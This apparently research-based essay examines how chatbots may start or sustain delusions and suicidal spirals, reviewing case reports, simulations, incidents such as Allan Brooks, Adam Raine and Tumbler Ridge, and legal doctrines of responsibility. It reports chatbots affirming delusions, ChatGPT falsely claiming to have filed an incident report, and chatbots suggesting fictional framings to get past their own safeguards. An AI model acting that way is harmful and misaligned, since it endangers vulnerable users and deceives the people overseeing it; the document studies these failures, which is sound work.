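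The daughter had adopted the belief from her mother and then helped sustain it in her. A chatbot that adopts a user's delusion and repeats it back could have a similar effect. The outcome of the case was unusual, because induced partners generally recover faster than inducers. Schopfer and Eshmawey cite a warning that separation may also increase the risk of a bad outcome, which could matter for a user who regards the chatbot as a friend.

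### From couples to chatbots

In *Technological folie à deux*, first posted in 2025, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) draw the most developed comparison with chatbots. Two of them treat patients in British mental health clinics, where they have seen chatbots play a similar part in emerging psychosis and mania.

Dohnány and colleagues call their mechanism "bidirectional belief amplification". A user expresses a belief, and the chatbot tends to validate it, because people who rate replies during training often prefer agreement. The user takes the confident reply as independent support and becomes more certain. The stronger belief then enters the chatbot's context and shapes its next replies. In extreme cases, they write, this loop resembles a folie à deux. Unlike Lasègue and Falret, they don't treat one party as the inducer, since each amplifies the other.

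They tested the idea by simulating 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a user with a given level of paranoia. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. In every conversation, the user began by saying that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch, asking whether this was deliberate, and adding, "Maybe I'm overthinking this, but it feels intentional." Another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

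The researchers then tested whether paranoia in one party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. They controlled for each party's own earlier ratings, the pairing of personas and how far the conversation had gone. The coefficients were 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, both statistically significant. The two parties therefore influenced each other to a fairly similar degree, as one would expect if neither were the sole inducer.

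Part of this result was built in, because the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. They did this to imitate how a chatbot might come to behave after a long exchange, but the simulation doesn't show that one would behave that way. The same model also wrote both sides of the conversation and rated them, and a simulated user may be far easier or far harder to sway than a person. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulation can reveal little about human minds. It also can't test who starts a harmful turn, since the simulated user always raised the suspicion. Mehta and colleagues' statistical test on real chat logs is better evidence that users and chatbots influence each other.

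### What separation can reveal about a user

Stopping the conversations should help a lot if the chatbot is the inducer and the user is the induced partner, but it should help much less if the user is the inducer, because the illness that produced the delusion is still there.

The results of such a test would be harder to interpret than this suggests. If the delusion persists after the user stops using the chatbot, the user may have started it, or may have taken it from the chatbot and made it their own, as in the communicated type. If the user recovers quickly with no other treatment, the chatbot was probably sustaining the delusion, but the user could still have started it. The mother in Geneva, for example, was an inducer, and her doctors thought that she benefited from being kept apart from her daughter.

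Separation is therefore a better test of who sustains a delusion than of who started it. If the woman with the noisy neighbour stopped using the chatbot and lost her suspicion within a week, that would suggest the chatbot had been sustaining it. One would still have to read the transcript to learn who first treated the suspicion as true.

### What happened to patients

Four detailed case reports give some idea of what happened when patients stopped using a chatbot, or at least of how they were treated. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes the most likely example of an induced user, a student in his twenties. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and he had not used drugs. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then talked to it about deeply personal matters. Within eight weeks he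 was severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that his ability to predict the stock market would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who became manic while she was probably fighting a virus and drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She had earlier symptoms of anxiety and depression and a family history of mood disorder. Her parents took away her phone and found thousands of messages to and from a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers.

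The other two are Ms. A, who believed she could talk to her dead brother, and the man with substance-induced mania.

| Patient | Chatbot use | Other treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student (Munkholm and Østergaard) | Unclear whether he stopped | Benzodiazepines (sedatives), given against his will | Recovered gradually after discharge; well seven months later |
| Ms. A, first episode (Pierre and colleagues) | Resumed after discharge | Antipsychotics and a sedative; stimulant withheld | Delusions gone at discharge after seven days; relapsed three months later |
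| Ms. A, second episode (Pierre and colleagues) | Planned to use ChatGPT only for work | The same antipsychotic | Discharged after three days without persistent delusions |
| Man in his thirties (Shah and Morrin) | Banned under his care plan | Antipsychotic, sleep medication and therapy; no psychedelics | Improved in two weeks; a later mild relapse or remnant of mania also cleared |
| Girl aged 13 (Aquilina) | Phone confiscated | Antipsychotic and a short course of sedatives | Mania gone after three weeks of treatment; depressive episode about two months after she first came to hospital |

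None of these cases isolates the effect of stopping. Ms. A relapsed after returning to ChatGPT, but Pierre and colleagues also report changes in her medication and a lack of sleep.

The man in his thirties comes closest to a test, because Shah and Morrin report that his care plan included "no ChatGPT". His family also restricted his access to a laptop. His sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded within two weeks, while he was taking an antipsychotic. The restriction stayed in place with his consent after he went home. Even so, when he entered a second hospital he was hypomanic (mildly manic) and had little insight into his condition. He then refused the antipsychotic but recovered over the following weeks.

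The restriction doesn't seem to have been enough by itself, and he didn't need medication for the last part of his recovery. The simplest explanation may be that the drugs he had taken before the episode wore off. Shah and Morrin can't say how much the chatbot contributed, if anything.

In the emergency department, the man turned down the antipsychotic, citing the chatbot's advice, but he accepted it once he was on the ward. Taking away a chatbot could therefore help by making other treatment possible, even if the delusion doesn't depend on the chatbot.

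The student's case is harder to explain by an earlier illness or drugs. Munkholm and Østergaard don't say in their abstract whether he stopped talking to ChatGPT. If he did, that might explain his recovery, since sedatives can calm a manic patient and restore sleep but aren't a specific treatment for delusions. Manic episodes can also end by themselves, though. The girl's later depressive episode and diagnosis of bipolar disorder suggest that she had an illness that would have needed treatment with or without the phone.

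Larger studies give numbers but little information about recovery. In Denmark, Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatric records for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have been made worse by chatbots, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The study didn't test whether these patients improved when they stopped using chatbots.

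In the Vanderbilt series, 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, which isn't necessarily a first mental illness. Bergson and colleagues report that 16 of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. At least 14 of the 17 must therefore have had a medication history, though for some it may have begun with the episode itself. Many of these patients may be more like the vulnerable induced partners that Arnone and colleagues found than the healthy ones that Lasègue and Falret described.

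Bergson and colleagues don't report what happened when patients stopped using chatbots. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study that would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records. The comparison could show whether delusions faded after the conversations ended or only after treatment began.

### Objections to the analogy

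Dohnány and colleagues anticipate the objection that a chatbot can't share a delusion because it has no illness and no beliefs. They make no strong claim that chatbots have beliefs, and use the word as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character who has them. The difference may matter little to the user during the conversation, because the user responds to what the chatbot writes and can be persuaded by an endorsement even if it is insincere.

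A human inducer is still ill after being separated from the other person, and may pass on the same delusion when the pair reunite. A chatbot with an empty context and no stored memories retains nothing from the old conversation, but the user could reintroduce the delusion in a few messages. The user may therefore need to stay away from the chatbot until their own conviction has weakened, even though clearing its context takes only a second.

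A chatbot also doesn't fit either traditional role. Dohnány and colleagues note that it yields too readily when challenged, and that a dissatisfied user can give it new instructions or start again. It resembles a submissive partner in that respect, but it also writes with the confidence of an expert. One assured Shah and Morrin's patient that everything it had told him was "rooted in real psychological science". In the classic picture, the induced partner doesn't seem to know more than the inducer. Dohnány and colleagues' other description, a "single-person echo chamber", may be more accurate, because the user's own ideas come back amplified and seem to have independent support.

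The analogy may also be wrong about how chatbots contribute to mania. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard doubts that reinforced false beliefs are the main cause. He proposes that a chatbot may lift an already elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage hypersexuality or keep the user from sleeping. Mania featured in at least three of the four case reports, so this objection applies to much of the clinical evidence.

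If Østergaard is right, a manic patient could improve after losing access to a chatbot even if the patient was never an induced partner. The 13-year-old girl recalled staying up five hours at night talking to her chatbot. Taking away her phone would have removed a source of false beliefs, but it might also have let her sleep.

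## What do documented incidents show?

In the best-documented incidents, the user usually raised the dangerous subject, the chatbot helped keep the conversation on it, and somebody missed a chance to stop it long before the end. Clinicians tend to meet patients after a crisis, but journalists and lawyers have published parts of the conversations, so we can ask the same five questions about each case: who first raised the theme, who first affirmed it, what kept it going, what chances to stop people missed, and what ended it.

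Some of these cases are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Allan Brooks gave a researcher his whole transcript. Adam Raine's messages are public mainly because his parents' lawyers quoted them in a lawsuit, and only fragments of Sewell Setzer's have appeared. OpenAI has confirmed what it did about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, but the published description of the chats comes from unnamed sources.

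### Allan Brooks and the theory of numbers

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that on May 6, 2025, Brooks, a father in Cobourg, Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about it. He then spent nearly 300 hours talking to the chatbot in almost three weeks, according to *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025). He came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break encryption and make levitation possible. He also became convinced that he was under surveillance, and he contacted cybersecurity agencies.

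Brooks raised the subject of mathematics, and he called the theory "my ideas" when he asked for an opinion of it. But much of his sense that it was important seems to have come from the chatbot. He and the chatbot picked the name "chronoarithmics" together. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of Hill and Freedman's article, reports that the chatbot told him the framework could have valuable real-world uses. This interested Brooks, who had owned a recruiting business until he had to dissolve it during his divorce. Five days in, he named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler his friends joked he would have when he got rich.

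He also kept doubting his ideas. According to the technology news site Futurism, he asked the chatbot more than 50 times for an honest opinion of them. When he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy."

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcript of over a million words with Brooks's permission. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he ran it through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025, two months before Brooks asked about pi. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages, more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

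These figures show what sustained the spiral but little about how it began. Chatbots often agree with people in ordinary conversations too, so the 85% would be more informative next to the same rate for users who came to no harm.

The figures suggest that Brooks's 50 reality checks didn't help because the answers weren't independent. Each time he asked, the chatbot's context presumably contained many of its earlier reassurances. If the answers had been independent, each with an 85% chance of unwavering agreement, about seven of the 50 would have wavered, yet Hill and Freedman report that ChatGPT always reassured him. The comparison is rough, because a reply can waver in tone and still reassure.

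Hill and Freedman credit a second opinion from Google's Gemini with ending his delusion. Gemini had probably seen none of the earlier conversation. In *DelusionEval*, a later Gemini model often endorsed delusions when it had to continue a conversation that was already harmful, so starting without the earlier conversation may have mattered more than switching to another company's chatbot.

Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which admitted that none of it was real, according to the radio station Michigan Public (2026). ChatGPT may have been agreeing with him again, since he had by then made it clear what he thought. When he then asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, it falsely assured him that it had done so and that human reviewers would look at a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot file such reports. Brooks then wrote to the company's support staff, who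 first sent him advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

These last failures came too late to affect Brooks's spiral, but other people were still in theirs. One of them, a man named James, believed he had to rescue his chatbot. He recognised himself when he read about Brooks in *The New York Times*.

The important chance to intervene in Brooks's case came earlier. According to Fortune (2025), Adler argues that OpenAI could have flagged some of the chatbot's behaviour while it was happening. The chatbot's agreement stood out because it was repeated over hundreds of hours, though no single message would have been as alarming as a threat or a suicide plan.

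Brooks told Michigan Public that he had no history of mental health problems, and that the episode left him with suicidal thoughts and shame. He is now suing OpenAI. The transcript confirms what the chatbot wrote but not his medical history.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI. Most of what follows comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC. The quoted messages are presumably genuine, but the lawyers chose them, and the lawyers' inferences from them are allegations.

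He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. Late that autumn, he wrote that he felt no happiness. In December, he raised the subject of suicide himself, writing that when his anxiety got bad, it was calming to know that suicide was possible. Shortly before he died, he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which was well before ChatGPT existed.

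It is harder to say when the chatbot first affirmed the idea. In December, it replied that he should feel no shame and that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". His parents read this as encouragement, but a counsellor might offer similar sympathy before asking how much danger the boy was in. By April, the chatbot's replies were no longer ambiguous. After he explained when he intended to die, it replied that his choice made complete sense, and it later offered to help him write a farewell letter.

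The best-known numbers in the case come from the lawyers, who counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. The counts show that the chatbot stayed on the subject at length, but not that it was pressing the idea on him. A chatbot's reply is usually much longer than a teenager's question and often repeats the question's wording, and advice to call a suicide prevention line also contains the word. The parents allege that staying on the subject was company policy, because OpenAI's instructions from May 2024 told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide.

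In its answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) likewise mentions that the chatbot suggested a help line "again and again". The parents' lawyers accept that it responded to his most explicit messages by gently suggesting that he reach out for help, but they object that it then carried on with the conversation. If so, the number of referrals can't show whether the chatbot was sustaining the danger, because it could recommend a help line and answer the next dangerous question a minute later.

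Fiction also helped keep the exchange going. In March, the chatbot told him it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing. Soon afterwards, it resisted one of his questions and gave him crisis resources. He answered that he was building a character, and it resumed. If the lawyers have the order of events right, the chatbot had suggested this excuse before he used it.

Adam seems to have wanted somebody to stop him. After one attempt, he wrote that he had tried to make his mother notice an injury and she had said nothing. Three days later, he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence in his room so someone would find it and intervene. The chatbot asked him not to, and proposed that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. It had also told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother. Of all the chances to stop, this one probably needed the least technology,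 because the chatbot only had to encourage him to tell his mother.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring had also detected the danger, flagging 377 messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 scored above 90%, so a system that reacted only to scores above 90% would have missed 94% of the flagged messages. The increase in flagged messages was a clearer sign than most of the individual scores. They rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Over roughly the same period, his use grew from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300.

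Nothing interrupted the exchange before he died. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices afterwards.

### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in early 2024. He had been talking to fictional characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Futurism's *Don't Look Away* describes his conversations as extensive and deeply intimate.

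*The New York Times* published an exchange in which a boy told a chatbot character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, that he sometimes thought about killing himself. The character told him not to talk like that and said it would die if it lost him. In this exchange, the boy raised the subject of suicide and the chatbot opposed it. But the chatbot's reply also made the relationship more important, and it answered a statement about his own life with romantic dialogue. A filter that looked only for encouragement of self-harm would not have flagged the reply.

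Unlike the other two conversations, this one was fiction from the start. Neither party ever had to pretend that a question was for a story, and it would have been hard for any reader to tell when the boy stopped writing in character. Even a complete transcript may not show when that happened.

The published fragments are too few to show who first treated suicide as a good idea, or whether anyone did. A judge allowed most of the family's claims to go forward, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, but that ruling doesn't decide whether they are true.

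### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five pupils and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. She wounded 27 other people. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the shooter had used ChatGPT for months to imagine mass murder.

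OpenAI knew about some of this eight months before the attack. In June 2025, its automated review system flagged an account whose user was describing scenarios of gun violence, according to Mother Jones (2026). Staff debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided the case didn't meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk, and banned the account. OpenAI confirmed to Canadian reporters that it had considered telling the police but decided against it (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

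The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ChatGPT ban with a second account, despite OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from returning. OpenAI discovered the account only after the police had announced her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

Nobody called the police. Survivors and families allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled staff who wanted to call, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

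Much less is certain about what the chatbot wrote. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes it as telling the shooter, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." The article also alleges that ChatGPT described violence to her in vivid detail and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. But it doesn't describe its sources, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026). If the account is accurate, the chatbot not only failed to object but also helped her keep talking about violence.

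The violent theme appears to have come from the user, since her descriptions set off the review in June. The chats may not show whether she would have attacked anyone without ChatGPT. The chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, how she obtained the weapons, and what mental health care is available in remote areas, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

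In another case, a chatbot may have influenced whom a user attacked. Suzanne Adams's son killed her in Connecticut in August 2025. A lawsuit described by Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) blames ChatGPT for turning him against her over months of delusional conversation. As in the invented story of the woman and her neighbour, the danger fell on someone outside the chat. A parent might notice a child's distress, and a user like Brooks can ask someone else for an opinion, but Adams had never used ChatGPT and, according to the suit, didn't know it was describing her as a threat.

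### What the cases have in common

| | Brooks | Raine | Setzer | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Full transcript | Chats chosen by the family's lawyers | Fragments and a lawsuit | Company statements; press account with undisclosed sources |
| **Raised the theme** | Brooks raised the mathematics | The user | The user, in the published exchange | Apparently the user |
| **First affirmed it** | Apparently the chatbot | Chatbot, between December and April | Unclear | Unclear |
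| **Kept it going** | Near-constant agreement | Replies that stayed on the subject; claims of fiction | An intimate role-play | A second account; allegedly, claims of fiction |
| **Missed chances** | Over 50 requests for honesty; unused classifiers | His wish for someone to intervene; 377 flagged messages | His disclosure to the character | Staff debate in June 2025; the failed ban |
| **Ended it** | A second chatbot | His death | His death | The attack and the shooter's death |

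A user who raises a dangerous subject may not want to pursue it. Brooks wanted to know if he was deluded, and Adam Raine at times wanted someone to find out that he was suicidal. Both gave the chatbot openings that a friend might have used to change the direction of the conversation. This weakens the defence that a chatbot only follows the user's lead, because following their lead at those moments would have meant helping them turn away from harm. Nothing that OpenAI has confirmed suggests that the Tumbler Ridge shooter was asking for help, so in her case the chatbot may have had no such opening.

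In three of these cases, the weak point was OpenAI's response to warning signs, not its ability to detect them. OpenAI had published tools that could detect ChatGPT's agreement with Brooks, its systems reportedly scored Adam Raine's messages as he sent them, and its staff discussed the Tumbler Ridge account months before the attack. Responding was harder than it looks in hindsight. A review team sees many people who write about violence and never hurt anyone, and nobody has published how many accounts looked as worrying as the Tumbler Ridge one in June 2025. Without that number, no one can judge whether a lower threshold for contacting the police would have singled out that user or sent officers to thousands of harmless people.

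Several incidents also involved fiction, but in different ways. Setzer's conversations were openly role-play. Adam Raine used a story as a reason for the chatbot to continue, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly did the same on the chatbot's advice. If a chatbot treats a fictional frame as enough reason to continue, the user can lead it into a harmful turn, or it can lead itself into one, as Qwen3.5 did in its written reasoning.

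Only Brooks recovered, by taking his question to another chatbot. This fits the evidence that a chatbot's earlier replies keep it going in the same direction, but one recovery can't prove it. Brooks was also an adult with unusually persistent doubts, and another chatbot could check his belief, whereas no second opinion could have refuted Adam Raine's despair in the same way.

### Why such cases can't give frequencies

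Reporters look for cases that are severe, surprising and well documented, and lawyers need a client, a serious injury and a defendant who arguably did something wrong. The table therefore doesn't show that users raise the theme in most harmful conversations, or that most such conversations end in death.

Selective reporting can distort the picture, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 conversations turn harmful, and that the user starts the harmful turn in 700 of them and the chatbot in 300. If the press and the courts take up one in 100 of the cases started by users but one in ten of those started by chatbots, because an unprovoked chatbot is more newsworthy, the public hears of seven cases started by users and 30 started by chatbots. Chatbots would then account for 81% of the known cases but 30% of all cases.

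Documented incidents could also overstate how often the user starts the harmful turn. Deaths get the most attention, and someone who dies by suicide has often been suicidal for a long time and is likely to raise the subject. Nobody knows the size of either selection effect, so nobody can correct for them.

The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how many conversations went wrong. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). People who were at the Tumbler Ridge school, including students, teachers and a principal, had just filed 30 of them (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Families of other victims had filed seven more in April. One user's conversations therefore probably account for well over half of the total. The number of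 suits depends on how many people an attack hurt and how many of them found a lawyer.

Publicity also affects which cases are reported. James understood what had happened to him because he had read about Brooks. People whose experience resembles a famous case are more likely to recognise what happened to them and come forward, and reporters who have covered one such case know what to look for in the next. Other kinds of spiral, such as a slow loss of confidence in one's doctor, may go unreported because readers have no published story to compare them with.

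The cases also lack a comparison group. Long hours, stored memories and flattering replies appear in several of them, but these may be nearly as common among heavy users who are well. To find out which features are dangerous, researchers would need to compare these cases with conversations that started similarly but ended harmlessly.

Some researchers use incidents as templates for tests instead of counting them. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, collected 18 reported cases, three for each of six conditions including psychosis, suicide and homicide. They chose conditions that had documented cases and acknowledge that the cases cover only "a narrow slice" of chatbot users. From the 18 cases, they generated 2,160 scenarios that varied the user's age, sex and income, and ran each with four models.

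According to a judging model, 37% of the replies it classified made the user's situation worse. This doesn't show how often chatbots do so in real conversations, because each scenario follows the pattern of a known disaster and the scripted user gets steadily worse whatever the chatbot writes. The judging model was also given each exchange without the earlier conversation, so it could have missed replies that were harmful only because of what came before. The method is good for investigating weaknesses that a single incident suggests, for example by testing whether another model would also have reassured a user like Brooks.

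Researchers can estimate frequencies only from conversations they select without knowing how those conversations ended. Sharma and colleagues' random sample of Claude conversations comes closest to this, but it can't show which users, if any, ended up like Brooks.

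## How should responsibility be divided between starting and sustaining?

Whoever starts a harm isn't automatically more to blame than whoever sustains it. A well-known account of the difference between doing and allowing harm counts both starting and sustaining harm as doing it. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot sustained a harm or merely failed to stop it. American courts consider what each party could foresee and control, with no special rule for starting or sustaining, and they can divide damages by percentage.

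### Foot's line between doing and allowing

In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot treats a harm as the result of a sequence of events, such as a poisoning that ends in death. In her account, people are agents of the harm if they start or sustain the sequence, and merely allow it if the sequence began without them and they let it run.

She illustrates this with a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide. Most of us think he may leave someone in danger elsewhere to die so that he can reach the five in time. But it seems wrong for him to run over a man trapped on the narrow road, even if he can't reach the five any other way, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Foot explains that people have a right not to be interfered with, and that overriding this right usually takes a better reason than refusing someone help.

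*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, an overview of the debate, quotes a later note in which Foot says that sustaining a sequence means keeping it going "when it would otherwise have come to an end", and that whoever does so initiates a new stage of it.

By that test, a chatbot that affirms a false belief sustains it if the belief would otherwise have faded. The woman with the noisy neighbour had just written that it was probably nothing when the chatbot told her the man was monitoring her, so the chatbot at least began a new stage. If a user's conviction is already fixed, one more affirmation may not affect it, and a defender could say that the chatbot did not sustain it.

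The overview gives a reason to doubt this defence. In a case by the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to shoot if the first hesitates. The victim would have died anyway, but the first assassin still killed him. A chatbot that endorses a violent plan may likewise do harm even if the user would have gone ahead without its endorsement.

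Elaboration is easier to classify because it adds something the user didn't have, such as a timeline of evidence or the wording of an accusation. Advice to keep a secret is harder to classify. When ChatGPT told Adam Raine it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother, it helped remove a possible barrier to his death. Foot seems to treat removing a barrier as a way of allowing harm, but the philosopher Jeff McMahan disagrees in some cases. Suppose a firefighter puts out a net for someone jumping from a burning building. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, McMahan counts this as doing harm, but if the firefighter moves it to save two other people, he counts it as allowing harm. A chatbot that steers a teenager away from his mother looks more like the enemy in this respect, since it didn't provide the protection it removed.

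On Foot's account, a chatbot that merely fails to object allows harm. Allowing harm can still be as bad as doing it. The philosopher James Rachels compared a man who drowns a child in a bathtub with one who finds the child drowning and does nothing, and argued that the two are equally bad. Foot agrees about this case but says it is special because we owe children a duty of care. The same duty would make a chatbot's failure to object more serious when the user is 14 or 16.

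An omission can start a harm when other people are relying on someone to act. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) recalls Foot's example of an actor who spoils a performance by not turning up, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. A chatbot character that presents itself as a therapist and ignores a suicidal remark may be in a similar position, because the user has reason to take its silence as professional judgment.

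Foot admits that it is sometimes impossible to pick out a single fatal sequence. In her example, one enemy makes a hole in a desert traveller's water barrel and another puts salt water inside. Many delusional spirals are at least as complicated, so we can use her distinction to classify what each party did, but not to decide how much of the outcome to assign to each.

### Does the starter deserve most of the blame?

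The view that whoever starts a harmful turn deserves most of the blame is most convincing when a competent adult plans an attack and then asks a chatbot for help. It is much weaker when a sleepless person asks whether a neighbour might be following her.

She could hardly have foreseen where her question would lead. Evidence of danger builds up as a conversation goes on, so whoever sustains it at message 300 usually has more warning than whoever started it at message 1. A company also sees patterns across many users, so it can foresee that some conversations will go badly wrong, even if it can't tell which ones.

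In principle, the user can stop most easily, by closing the app, but someone who believes the chatbot is a conscious friend, or the only one who understands, may find that almost impossible. The chatbot could often change direction with one reply. But a company that interrupts every worrying conversation will also turn away people whom talking would have helped. Still, encouraging a boy to let his mother find out that he is suicidal has very little downside.

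Impairment weakens the claim further. We blame people less for what they do when they are psychotic, manic or very young, as many of the users in these cases were. A chatbot that sustains a harmful turn can also deepen the user's impairment, which makes the user less able to stop. However, excusing the user doesn't automatically add to anyone else's blame, because there isn't a fixed amount of blame to divide. Suzanne Adams's son may have been too ill to be fully responsible for killing her, but OpenAI's responsibility would still depend on what it did and what it could have prevented.

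### Why the company answers for the chatbot

A chatbot can't pay compensation, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. The company that makes it chooses how to train it, what personality to give it, what it remembers and when staff review a conversation. Because of these choices, what looks like an omission can be the result of something the company did. For example, if a chatbot fails to object because its training rewarded agreement, the company helped cause its silence.

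The company can reply that nobody there wrote or expected the harmful sentence, and that users shape what a chatbot writes. Those are reasons to reduce the company's share of responsibility in some cases, but not to assign that share to the chatbot. Carmakers don't foresee individual crashes either, and we still expect them to design brakes for ordinary drivers.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

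### What courts ask

Five legal doctrines do most of the work in American lawsuits over chatbots. Details vary by state.

| Doctrine | Question for the court | Does it concern starting or sustaining? |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate cause | Did the harm follow closely and foreseeably enough from the defendant's conduct? | Either; a long exchange can make the harm easier to foresee |
| Superseding cause | Did a later, independent act break the link between the conduct and the harm? | Mostly sustaining, because it depends on what happened between the trigger and the harm |
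| Comparative fault | What percentage of the fault belongs to each party? | Both |
| Design defect | Did the company's design make the product unreasonably dangerous? | Mostly sustaining if the defect is constant agreement; starting if it is a missing age check |
| Failure to warn | Would an adequate warning have prevented the harm? | Mostly starting, because warnings usually come before use |

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a deliberate act that cuts off the responsibility of anyone who acted earlier. They have made exceptions when the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital or jail does, and when the defendant's wrongdoing produced a mental state in which the person couldn't control the impulse.

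If a court strictly applies the traditional rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation, it doesn't matter whether the chatbot started the suicidal thoughts or sustained them. If the court asks whether the suicide was foreseeable, sustaining them matters a great deal, because a suicide is hard to describe as an independent later event when the chatbot was discussing it with the user until shortly before. But a company can answer that discussing a danger isn't the same as causing it, and that crisis lines discuss suicide every day.

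Comparative fault comes closest to dividing responsibility in the way this question suggests. California's Civil Code makes people liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves. Suppose a jury puts a user's losses at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the user and 40% to the company. In California, the user would recover $400,000. Under a rule Florida adopted in 2023, a person more than half at fault for their own harm generally recovers nothing. If the user started the harmful turn, a jury that thinks the starter always bears most of the blame would reduce the user's compensation in California but could eliminate it in Florida.

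Courts also have rules for injuries to people who were already ill. A defendant who injures an unusually vulnerable person usually has to pay for the whole injury, even if a healthier person would have suffered less. But a defendant who worsens an existing condition usually pays only for the worsening. This second rule is probably the closest injury law comes to a rule about sustaining. It can be applied to a delusion that lasted three extra months, but it is much harder to apply to a death, which can't be divided into a part that would have happened anyway and a part the defendant added.

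### The Garcia ruling

The most detailed early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the suit Sewell Setzer's mother brought in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In May 2025, Judge Conway let most of the claims proceed. Because she was deciding whether to dismiss the case, she had to assume that the mother's factual allegations were true.

Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, argued that it owed the boy no duty. Florida courts hold a defendant liable for another person's suicide only if the defendant owed that person a duty, and the boy's mother conceded that the company had never had physical custody of him. Judge Conway found a duty on a ground other than custody. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" of harming others must take precautions if they can control the risk. She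 held that the company had allegedly created such a risk by releasing the app.

The relevant act in this reasoning is releasing the app, which happened before the conversation began, so the reasoning applies regardless of who raised the subject of suicide. It also doesn't require the company to have known that this particular boy was in danger.

Judge Conway also distinguished the app's design from its content. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so the maker of a film isn't liable under product law for a viewer who imitates it. She allowed the product claims only to the extent that they arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, human mannerisms, or no way to exclude indecent content. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those alleged defects.

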